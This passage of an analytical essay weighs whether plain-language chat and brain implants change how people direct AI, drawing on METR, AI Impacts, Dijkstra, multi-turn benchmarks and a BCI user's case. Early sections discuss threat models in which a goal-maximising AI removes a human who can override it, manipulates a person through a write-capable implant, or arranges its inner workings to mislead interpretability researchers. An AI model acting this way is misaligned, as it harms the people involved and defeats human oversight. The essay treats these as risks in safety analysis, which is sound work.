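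An unwilling AI would be a different case. niplav argues that a system which pursues a goal as hard as it can has a reason to get rid of anyone who could interfere, and a person who can override it through an implant is an obvious target. niplav assumes that AI systems are maximisers of this kind, but real ones might not be. A system with milder or more mixed goals could tolerate a human partner indefinitely. The person's safety would then depend on the AI's character and very little on the speed of the link.

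Competition could also limit how long a direct link helps. While the AI is the weaker partner, a person adds a lot to the pair. Once the AI is better than people at most of the work, the person becomes the bottleneck, and a pair that waits for human input will probably lose to an AI that doesn't. No one knows how long this would take. According to a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which a reader named Robbo quoted in a comment on niplav's post, even Kurzweil thought direct connections would let people keep pace with AGI for only a couple of additional decades. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks it would be a few weeks or months.

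The link would also have to arrive in time. Musk told Urban that he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface. *We have to Upgrade*, which was in circulation by 2023, gave rough guesses that people would need about 15 years to enhance themselves and had about 6 years of control left, with very large uncertainty about both. One commenter thought 15 years was far too optimistic, because even a method that already worked in chimpanzees would probably take that long to adapt and test for humans.

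Musk predicted in a July interview with The Economist that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and he doubted that humans will be in control in ten, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post that summarises the interview. Merge Labs expects to need many years to develop a technology that doesn't exist yet. If both are right, AI will reach that level before the technology is ready, and the third premise would be of little practical use even if it were true.

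A link might still help in more limited ways. The commenter who doubts that people can keep up thinks some enhancement could improve early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. The same commenter suggests that implants might let the leaders of the United States and China verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. That would be extremely valuable if it worked, but it would connect people to each other rather than to an AI.

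niplav's own verdict is mild. Collecting the arguments raised niplav's estimate of the value of implant research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, while other work, such as finding out what goes on inside AI models, still looked more promising. The deciding consideration was that implants seem to offer a constant increase in speed and no clear change in the way people and AI interact.

### Influence from machine to brain

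The implants that people use today mostly send information out of the brain. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of the first person to receive a Neuralink device, describes electrodes that read signals from the patient's motor cortex so that he can move a cursor and play chess. The kind of merge Musk described would also have to send information into the brain, so that a person could have the feeling of "Aha! I got it" when the AI finds an answer. Merge Labs hopes to eventually build a device that both reads from and writes to the brain, and Subsense wants to stimulate neurons as well as record from them.

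niplav fears that an AI with such access could take control of the person. People have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it on them. There is no reason to think the brain has a similar defence against interference with its neurons. Designers could restrict the AI to a few signals in one small region, but this would make the link less useful, and the parts of the brain are so interconnected that it might not contain the danger. An implant that only reads would close off this route, though the AI might learn about human psychology faster. These are arguments from general facts about the brain, and nobody has tested them. They do make it seem reckless to give write access to an AI that one doesn't already trust.

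A less dramatic problem is that a person may be unable to tell which thoughts are their own. Urban presents it as an attraction that if the AI disagrees with a person's plan, the debate that follows will feel like thinking. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows the chatbot wrote it and can decide how far to trust it. In Norman's account of using a machine, the last step is to compare the result with the goal, but this is no check if the machine can change the goal. A person and an AI might agree perfectly because the person had changed. Sotala and Yampolskiy also raise this possibility in their survey, and mention the term "cyborg values" for values that differ from ordinary human ones because of such connections.

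Machines can influence people through a screen, without electrodes. Altman's evidence that the merge had begun was that phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he wrote that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. niplav gives a stranger example, in which an AI knows that researchers are inspecting its inner workings and arranges them to suggest that it is suffering from a lack of contact with the outside world. An implant that writes to the brain would add a more direct route to the existing ones.

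The safest link, one that only reads from the brain, is therefore also the least like a merge. It could be a much faster way to give instructions, and if the first two premises hold it might produce a discontinuity in bits per second, but the AI would remain as separate from the person as before. A link that could make the AI feel like part of the person would also let the AI change that person, so it would be sensible to accept one only from an AI whose goals were already known to be good.

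## The view that the change is gradual and driven by capability

On both the plain-language view and the brain-link view, the discontinuity comes from a new channel for directing machines. On a third view, there is no discontinuity. People get new ways of directing machines once the machines are capable enough to use them, and because the machines improve gradually, so does what people can do with them.

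### Plain language before capable models

People could type English to a computer long before doing so was useful. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that kept up a typed conversation by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could work out which block a person meant and pick it up on request, but only in a simulated world of toy blocks. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, which let millions of people talk to their phones, but it was useful mainly for simple tasks such as setting timers and checking the weather.

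Much of the gain from directing computers in plain language arrived when models could understand almost any request and do something useful about it. People could already type ordinary sentences to ELIZA in the 1960s and get a reply, much as they do with a chatbot today. If ordinary sentences were enough, much of the gain should have arrived then, or with Siri at the latest.

Graphical interfaces have a similar history, since the ideas in Sketchpad also became practical only once computers were powerful enough. Karpathy and Willison's experience in late 2025 fits this view too, because their agents became trustworthy while the two men kept asking for things in the same way.

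This is a strong argument that plain language was not sufficient. It is a weaker argument that the interface adds nothing, because a capable model isn't much use either if nobody can easily instruct it. For most of this history there were no capable models, so nobody could observe that case. The best-known possible example is the launch of ChatGPT, which put a chat window on a kind of model that already existed.

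### A year of faster models

If the change comes from the models, it should continue while the interface stays much the same. The best recent evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

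The estimate is rough. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

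A benchmark normally gives every model the same task in much the same form, so a new way of giving instructions can't explain much of the faster rise in scores. For the same reason, if a better interface did help people, benchmark scores would not reflect most of the benefit. The METR result shows that the models are improving quickly, but it doesn't show how much a change of interface could add.

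METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Researchers presumably get much of that help by instructing agents in plain language, so the interface may be necessary for the acceleration. But researchers could already write to models in English in 2024, when the models were much less helpful.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best models across the industry started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI accounted for most of that speedup, and Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. So perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later, and AI assistance contributed little. This is a good objection to METR's account of the cause, although METR saw evidence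 that it could not publish. The objection makes little difference to the question of interfaces, because on either account the change is in how companies build the models.

Even this acceleration is far short of a discontinuity, which would require progress to arrive ten years early. Doubling the pace for a year fits two years of progress at the old pace into one, so the models arrive one year early. If the pace had actually tripled, they would arrive two years early. The faster pace also means that any interface would need a larger jump to count as a discontinuity, because ten years of progress at the new pace equals twenty at the old one.

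### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the size of warships to deaths from syphilis, to find out how common discontinuities are. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Ten events caused a robust jump of a century or more, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

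The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these results as a loose upper bound. Some of the trends also cover many centuries, and on average a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years.

The list of jumps includes the telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the Eiffel Tower, which was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record structure height. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the temperature at which such materials work. But AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI, was less than ten years ahead on error rate, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. Penicillin did not cause a ten-year jump in progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

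The kind of measure also matters. AI Impacts distinguishes features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what the product is for, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day. It counted jumps of a century or more in 11 of 16 trends in product features and in none of the six trends in product performance, though six is a small sample. The speed of a control channel is a feature, while what people can get an AI to do is much closer to performance. An implant could easily set a record for bits per second while helping people get only slightly more done.

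The telegraph is probably the best precedent for the view that a new channel alone can cause a discontinuity. The people at each end were no cleverer than before, but a short message crossed the Atlantic at a speed the earlier trend would have taken thousands of years to reach. The result still depends on the measure, since AI Impacts found no ten-year jump between 1840 and 2015 in how much information telecommunications could carry over a given distance.

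AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives some reasons why jumps are rare on measures people care about. One is that a new product usually replaces something only slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but almost all of them already had one. A brain link for healthy people would likewise replace a keyboard and a microphone, which work quite well.

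A common explanation for the exceptions to gradual progress is that either no partial version of the technology works, as with a nuclear chain reaction, or few people were working on it, as with early aircraft. The second condition hardly applies to AI, which attracts enormous investment. It fits brain implants better, so a jump in implant performance seems more likely than a jump in AI.

AI Impacts leaves out measures that start from zero. When the first Xootr scooter came off the production line, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. "Words per minute written by thought" also started from zero. AI Impacts considers such cases common and uninteresting, because an important new thing would also improve some broader measure that was already rising. For someone with paralysis, that measure could be how fast they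 can communicate by any means, including an eye tracker. The rule seems right for comparing one channel with another, but it can hide how much changes for a person who had no usable channel.

### Bostrom on implants

The base rate is a reason to doubt that any particular technology will bring a leap. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons for doubt specific to brain implants. According to *SRG 4*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, he concluded that such implants seem unlikely to produce superintelligence.

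He started with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. People with a severe disability may reasonably accept them, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. Enhancement is also harder than therapy. An implant can help a paralysed person by doing the job of a severed nerve, but to help a healthy person it has to outperform their eyes, ears and hands, which already let them use an external computer without surgery.

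The senses are also fast. Bostrom put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of the brain is dedicated to processing its signals. He thought the hard work happens after the information arrives. More data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up nearly all of the brain, also improved. Upgrading them all would amount to building artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could do that would not need to implant it in a person.

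This is convincing as an argument about superintelligence, but it applies only in part to directing AI. The retina's capacity is a measure of input, whereas directing a machine depends on output, and people speak and type at a tiny fraction of the retina's rate. So Bostrom's figures don't rule out a useful implant that speeds up output. His medical evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. It includes a study of Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants, who did worse on tests of verbal fluency and memory, but that result may not apply to devices that only record from the brain's surface.

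Deciding what to ask for seems to remain the hard part when people direct AI by thought. Someone who asks an agent to organise a party has to decide who should come and how much to spend, and an implant wouldn't help them decide any faster.

Some of Bostrom's readers replied that a person and a machine together could have the best abilities of each. Their example was chess, where a competent player with a program on a laptop could for a time beat both the best humans and far more powerful computers. But those players got their advantage with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and an implant would have saved them only the few seconds it takes to enter a move.

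### People and organisations as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect the effects of AI to arrive gradually, but they think the pace is limited by how fast people and organisations change rather than by capability. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat this as a reason to relax, and want to know whether testing could become faster too.

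The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a technology can be normal in this sense and still change almost everything.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers leading agents produced. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the faster progress since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a lot of what people want from an agent, such as better customer retention, isn't well specified. So if benchmark progress doubles in pace, progress in what people can get done could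 speed up by much less.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a new way of directing AI will often speed up a step that was already quick. A drug company whose scientists could direct an AI by thought would still have to recruit patients and wait to see how the drug affected them.

Their position also suggests an argument for interfaces, though they don't make it. If the slow part is people learning to use AI and deciding when to trust it, an interface that made this easier would help where a more capable model might not. Interfaces could therefore matter more as models improve. The benefit would probably still come gradually, because firms take years to rewrite their procedures.

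### Thresholds

The best reply to this view is that smooth progress in a machine doesn't guarantee smooth progress in how people use it. AI Impacts gives the example of boats, which may improve gradually until one can reach the next island.

Agents could easily have a threshold like this. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 37 percent of the time, so somebody has to watch it. At 99.9 percent per step it finishes 90 percent of the time, and for many jobs it makes sense to check only the result. The improvement per step is less than one percentage point, but the person has gone from operator to supervisor. This may be roughly what happened to Willison, who described the models of November 2025 as only incrementally better.

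The change could come from a steady rise in capability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and METR describes the trend in its original data as smooth. But the evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

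AI Impacts answers the threshold argument with an example about guns. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one, and buyers would pay much more for it. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not rise much. AI Impacts admits that the argument is theoretical, and it doesn't fit AI especially well. The gun makers know where the threshold is, whereas nobody seems to have known how reliable an agent had to be before programmers would stop watching it. AI companies also compete on price, so users probably keep much of the gain.

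A better answer is that people and tasks differ. AI Impacts makes this point about machines overtaking humans, whose skill levels vary widely, and it applies to delegation too. Programmers may cross the threshold early because they can quickly see whether code runs, while a lawyer who can't easily spot a wrong citation will probably cross it later. Each person's change may be sudden, but across an economy the changes would be spread over years, so the overall change would be fast but gradual.

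Gradual progress could still become extremely fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold, because their experiments also need computing power and good ideas get harder to find. If each improvement in AI then speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

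AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop could feel much like a discontinuity but wouldn't strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It doubted that the loop would be so strong, because feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. METR's assessment, which came years later, makes that doubt harder to sustain.

The threshold reply is right that change can be abrupt, but it attributes the abruptness to what the AI can do. A new interface could cause an abrupt change by itself only if the AI had built up a lot of ability that a bad interface kept people from using. The example of the guns suggests this should be rare, because anyone who noticed the unused ability could make money by building a better interface sooner.

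## Whether people can say what they want

Decades before computers could follow an English sentence, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that this ability would do people little good. He was opposing a proposal that resembles the case for today's assistants. Its supporters held that programming demands great care because the machine carries out its instructions exactly, including obvious mistakes, and that letting people instruct it in their native language would make their lives easier by shifting more of the burden to the machine.

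Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can increase the work for both person and machine rather than just shift it from one to the other. He also thought that formal languages protect their users, because a formal text only has to obey a few simple rules, and those rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that native languages allow. He wrote that the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". His main evidence was the history of mathematics. He held that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

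He suspected that machines of this kind would be as hard to make as to use. Companies have since made them, so only his claim about using them is still in question. When someone asks an agent in English for a program, the agent still writes it in a formal language such as Python, which rejects malformed code. But no formal rule can detect that a working program does something the person didn't want.

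The natural reply to Dijkstra is that people instruct each other in ordinary language and mostly get what they want, because a capable listener can work out what an imprecise request means. A friend who agrees to book a room for a retirement party won't book a lecture theatre. Dijkstra was thinking of machines that couldn't do this. If models become as good at it as a friend, they should be no harder to instruct.

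If this reply is right, plain language removes most of the difficulty of directing a machine, whereas on Dijkstra's view it would move the difficulty into stating the goal, where people get no error message for doing it badly. Each side is right about some failures. Some happen because the model misinterprets the request, and these are becoming less common. Others happen because the person left out something important or hasn't decided what they want.

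### What a request leaves out

Subramonyam and colleagues' account of the gulf of envisioning explains why people find it hard to form a good request. Ram and colleagues start instead from the details a request leaves open, which makes it easier to see what the machine should do. If the person doesn't care about a detail, any reasonable choice will do. If they have an answer in mind but haven't said it, the machine has to ask or work it out. If they haven't decided yet but would accept some options and reject others, asking them what they want doesn't help much, and showing them a few possibilities is probably better.

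People often leave out a constraint because it seems too obvious to mention. Goals that form during the work are harder to handle because they don't exist yet when the person gives instructions. The DeepMind study of mathematicians found that this happens in research. It also happens with toasts, where a speaker may recognize a good joke about Taylor without being able to describe it beforehand. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

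People also leave things out of their requests because of the capability gap, their uncertainty about what models can do. Ziems and colleagues note that this uncertainty has persisted even as models have improved. Rapid improvement may make it worse, because what someone learned about a model's limits last year may no longer be true.

Suppose the organiser of the retirement party gives an agent a spreadsheet and writes, "Clean up the guest list." There are at least three reasonable readings:

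- Fix the spelling and merge duplicate entries.
- Take off everyone who has declined.
- Cut the list down to the number of people the room can hold.

Asking the organiser "Should anyone come off the list?" would show which of these they want. "No" means they want the list tidied, "yes, the people who can't come" means they want it updated, and "yes, we only have forty seats" means they want it shortened. The question takes a few seconds to answer, while a wrong guess could be quite embarrassing if the agent goes on to write to the people it has removed.

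Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a formula for this kind of problem. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* a possible intent and *R* a response, then

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over all the possible intents. The first factor is about carrying out a task once the intent is clear, and the second is about inferring the intent.

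For example, suppose the three readings have a 60, 25 and 15 percent chance of being what the organiser meant, and the agent carries out the reading it chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. If it always chooses the most likely reading, it gives the organiser what they want 54 percent of the time. A much better model that carries out its choice correctly 99 percent of the time would still reach only 59 percent. The weaker model would reach 90 percent if it first asked the organiser which reading they meant.

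Liu and colleagues conclude that bigger models can't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. A bigger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants. This is right if the conversation is all the model has. But an agent, like a human assistant, can open the spreadsheet and see that it has no duplicates, or find the email in which the restaurant offers a room for forty. So the limit depends on what the agent can find out, and a more capable agent with more access can find out more, though it can't discover a preference that the organiser hasn't formed.

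### How professionals write for an AI and for a colleague

People with a lot of experience of AI don't seem to treat it as a capable listener yet. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all of whom regularly used AI for longer tasks. Each picked a project that would take a few months, then spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI. The researchers gave no advice on how to write for either, partly to see what people would do naturally.

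The descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175, though lengths varied a lot from person to person. For a colleague, people gave a general direction, explained why the project mattered and asked questions such as whether the colleague would be interested. For the AI, all 16 participants specified what it should produce, and eight said where it should look for information. One participant planning a home renovation listed the local building and planning departments and social media posts by people who had done similar work.

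Many also set rules for when the AI had to stop. A participant who wanted a literature review made it wait for her approval of the search criteria. Another, who expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead", demanded a daily report on what it had learned, where it was stuck and whether it had changed its mind.

The participants said they trusted a colleague to "read between the lines". One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated product that was very hard to maintain, whereas a person would see that the project needed something simple. The participants were making the capable-listener reply in their own words, but they thought AI was not a capable listener.

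People who could write anything chose something close to a program, and Dijkstra would probably have felt vindicated. But the study measured what participants believed an AI needs. Nobody gave either version to an AI, so we can't tell whether the extra 171 words would have improved the result. The participants had models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 in mind, and some of their caution may have been a habit from using even older ones.

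The comparison also makes human listeners look slightly better than they are. A colleague can manage with 175 words partly because they already know the team and can ask about the rest at the next meeting. People who give work to strangers on crowdsourcing platforms have the same trouble. According to earlier research that Petridis and colleagues review, requesters often start with a vague idea of what they need and improve their instructions after seeing the workers' first, often wrong, attempts. That suggests much of the difficulty comes from a lack of shared background, which would be a problem with any newcomer. An AI that remembers previous projects and can read the team's documents would have more of that background.

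### Patients with a chatbot

The best evidence on the general public comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that a scenario was happening to them and chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

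When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent, about the same as the control group.

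Poor prompts explain only part of this. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in between 66 and 73 percent of the conversations, depending on the model. So the success rate fell from about 95 percent to about 69 while people described their symptoms and the model replied. The larger drop came after the conversation, to less than 35 percent, even though many of these people had already seen a correct answer on the screen.

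That second loss belongs to the gulf of evaluation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39 percent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Someone without medical training can't easily tell which of two plausible diagnoses fits.

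The first loss was partly due to what people said. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later. The models were also unreliable. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

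This case doesn't fit Dijkstra's argument well. The patients didn't know which symptoms mattered, and writing in a formal language wouldn't have helped them know. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. A model that asked the right ones could have recovered much of the first loss, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might have reduced the second.

The models in the study are also old now. The participants were reading from a script and weren't ill, so they may have described the symptoms less carefully than real patients would. For these reasons, the figures aren't a reliable estimate of how people do with current chatbots. The study is still strong evidence that a model's score on a fully described problem can be a poor predictor of how much the model helps an ordinary person.

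### When the request arrives in pieces

In conversation people rarely say everything at once. They start with the main point, read the reply and add the rest as it occurs to them. Being able to do this is supposed to be an advantage of plain language over a form or a program, but models have been surprisingly bad at handling requests given a bit at a time.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The original gives his rate of work, the number that melt and the total he wants in a single message. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies one of these facts in each later message. Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models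 on six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the information came in pieces.

The models could still do the tasks. Their best attempts were only about 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. They tended to give a full answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then to keep that answer when new facts contradicted it. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in the two models the researchers tested for this. Models that reason at length before replying did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

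For two models, Laban and colleagues also measured what happens when the user repeats things. The scores are percentages, averaged over four of the tasks:

| How the information reaches the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces, listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
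| One piece per message, with the earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

This test isolates the effect of interaction, because the model and the facts are the same in every row. GPT-4o goes from 59 to 91 percent just because the facts arrive together. But users don't need a new interface to get this gain. They can type everything into one message if they know it all before they start, though often they don't.

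Newer models have improved, though unevenly. Laban's team retested the problem on models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the average drop in accuracy had shrunk only from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost just 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on four of the original tasks and found that its score fell from 92.7 to 48.5 percent.

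By October 2026 some models were much better at programming. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy in every version of the code task, although eight models lost an average of 36 percentage points across code, databases, software commands and maths. GPT-5.2 had scored 39 percent on code in pieces in Liu and colleagues' similar but not identical test. The improvement may be one result of the enormous effort companies have put into coding agents.

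A fall is also not inevitable outside programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that required looking up documents, for example to find a film and then its director's birthplace. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model overall, lost 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The weaker Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, but its answers became less consistent from one run to the next.

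Training seems able to close this gap in these tests. Liu and colleagues think it can't, because the user's words leave the intent ambiguous. But by the last message the user has supplied every fact, and models do nearly as well as on the original request when they get the same pieces in one list. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a request given in pieces as they would answer the complete request. The models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their original performance. So this failure looks like a fault in the models that developers can fix, and it is little evidence about whether people can state their goals.

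All of these conversations used simulated users, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the results. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' test never objects when the model makes a false assumption. Real people often would, which should help, but they also change their minds. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points when the user proposed a change and made it, and by 8.1 points when they proposed one and then dropped it. The models had trouble identifying which version of the request still applied.

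*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has a more realistic design. It compares a user who gives all the requirements at the start with one who adds them gradually, and with one who also reports problems in the software so far. Even so, when the Oxford researchers replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants. A model's results with simulated patients also poorly predicted its results with people.

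### Clarifying questions

If a request could mean several things, the obvious remedy is for the AI to ask the user which one they meant. Petridis and colleagues' participants wanted an AI that would question their goals and point out ambiguities before it started work. Liu and colleagues reasonably object that people usually expect an immediate answer and find repeated questions annoying. They think models guess early because training rewards it.

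Both could be right, depending on how much time a wrong guess wastes. An agent asked to write a toast should just write one, because a misreading loses the speaker only half a minute and the draft will show them what they forgot to say. But if there is a 40 percent chance that an agent will spend an hour on the wrong thing, not asking wastes 24 minutes on average, far more than the 30 seconds it takes to answer a question. As people delegate longer tasks, asking should become worthwhile more often.

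Models don't seem to be good at judging when to hold back from acting yet. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that letting models reason before replying raised their scores on long conversations by 7 to 14 percentage points, but the improvement was smallest on tests of whether the model could avoid acting too soon.

Asking questions also helps less if the model can't use the answers. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), coding agents received vague descriptions of software projects and could question a simulated user. The best agent scored only 38.2 percent overall. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower. The projects were hard enough that many failures probably came from building the software rather than from learning what the user wanted. *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores these two skills separately on 100 software tasks. An agent questions a simulated client,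 then gets one mark for how well it understood the requirements and another for whether the software works.

### Restating the request and generating an interface

A second remedy is to rewrite a rambling conversation as one complete instruction before the model acts on it. Liu and colleagues do this with a separate model, which they call a mediator, that follows rules derived from a handful of earlier conversations that went wrong. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6 percent and the scores of the two other models by about 20 points. When they tried a tool that only recalled facts from earlier in the conversation on GPT-4o-mini, its score rose by about 3 points, so forgetting was not the main problem.

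The mediator recovered only about half of what GPT-5.2 had lost. Users can get some of the same benefit without a mediator. Laban's team advises people whose conversation has gone off course to ask the model to summarise their requests, then start a new chat with the summary. They can also read and correct the summary, which they can't do if a mediator works out of sight. In Handa and Azad's study, restating the question removed the whole gap for some systems, which picked out names and key terms before searching for documents. With other ways of searching, it removed only part of the gap.

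Both of these remedies keep the conversation in words. Xie and Xie (2026), in *Software as Content*, think the words are part of the problem. Someone comparing rental cars may want one that is cheaper or closer to the airport, and writing a new sentence for each adjustment is awkward. In their system, the agent answers the first request by building a small application for the task, with filters, buttons and a map or table. Using a control sends the agent a precise instruction, and the application changes as the task goes on.

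Sliders should suit people who haven't decided what they want, because it is easier to recognise a good option than to describe one. They would also have some appeal for Dijkstra, because a row of sliders is a narrow interface that excludes most kinds of nonsense, and the machine now designs it.

The evidence that it helps is weaker than the argument for it. Xie and Xie tried their system on example tasks but didn't measure how well people did with it. They summarise a user study of GenerativeGUI, which adds controls to a chat during the conversation. People in that study finished tasks faster and with less mental effort than with text alone, but they could be less effective when the controls offered too few options for clarifying a request.

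As that last result suggests, a menu can leave out the option a person wants, even when a model writes the menu moments before the person sees it. If the organiser wants to seat Taylor away from a former boss, and the application only has controls for price, date and number of guests, there is no seating option for the organiser to recognise. Xie and Xie therefore keep a text box beside the controls for anything the agent didn't offer.

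## What brain-computer interfaces can do as a control channel

Casey Harrell has ALS, and by 2023 hardly anyone could understand his speech. He could communicate at about 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters, or slightly slower by typing letter by letter with a mouse he moved with his head. Now he tries to say the words, and electrodes in his brain record the commands meant for muscles that no longer carry them out.

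Much of the best evidence on how well an implant works as an everyday control channel comes from Harrell. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on his first 22 months with the device. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, describes his daily life with it, and Harrell wrote his half through the implant.

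### From attempted speech to text

Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, in four small grids of 64, in the strip of Harrell's left motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Sergey Stavisky, one of the researchers, says in Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) that this area is "trying to send these commands to the muscles". The electrodes are 1.5 millimetres long and can detect individual neurons firing, and wires connect them to sockets fixed to his skull.

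The system samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, far more data than the decoder needs, so it reduces every 20 milliseconds of samples to two numbers per electrode. One is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron fired. The other is the strength of the signal in the frequency range where such firing shows up. With 256 electrodes, this produces 512 numbers 50 times a second.

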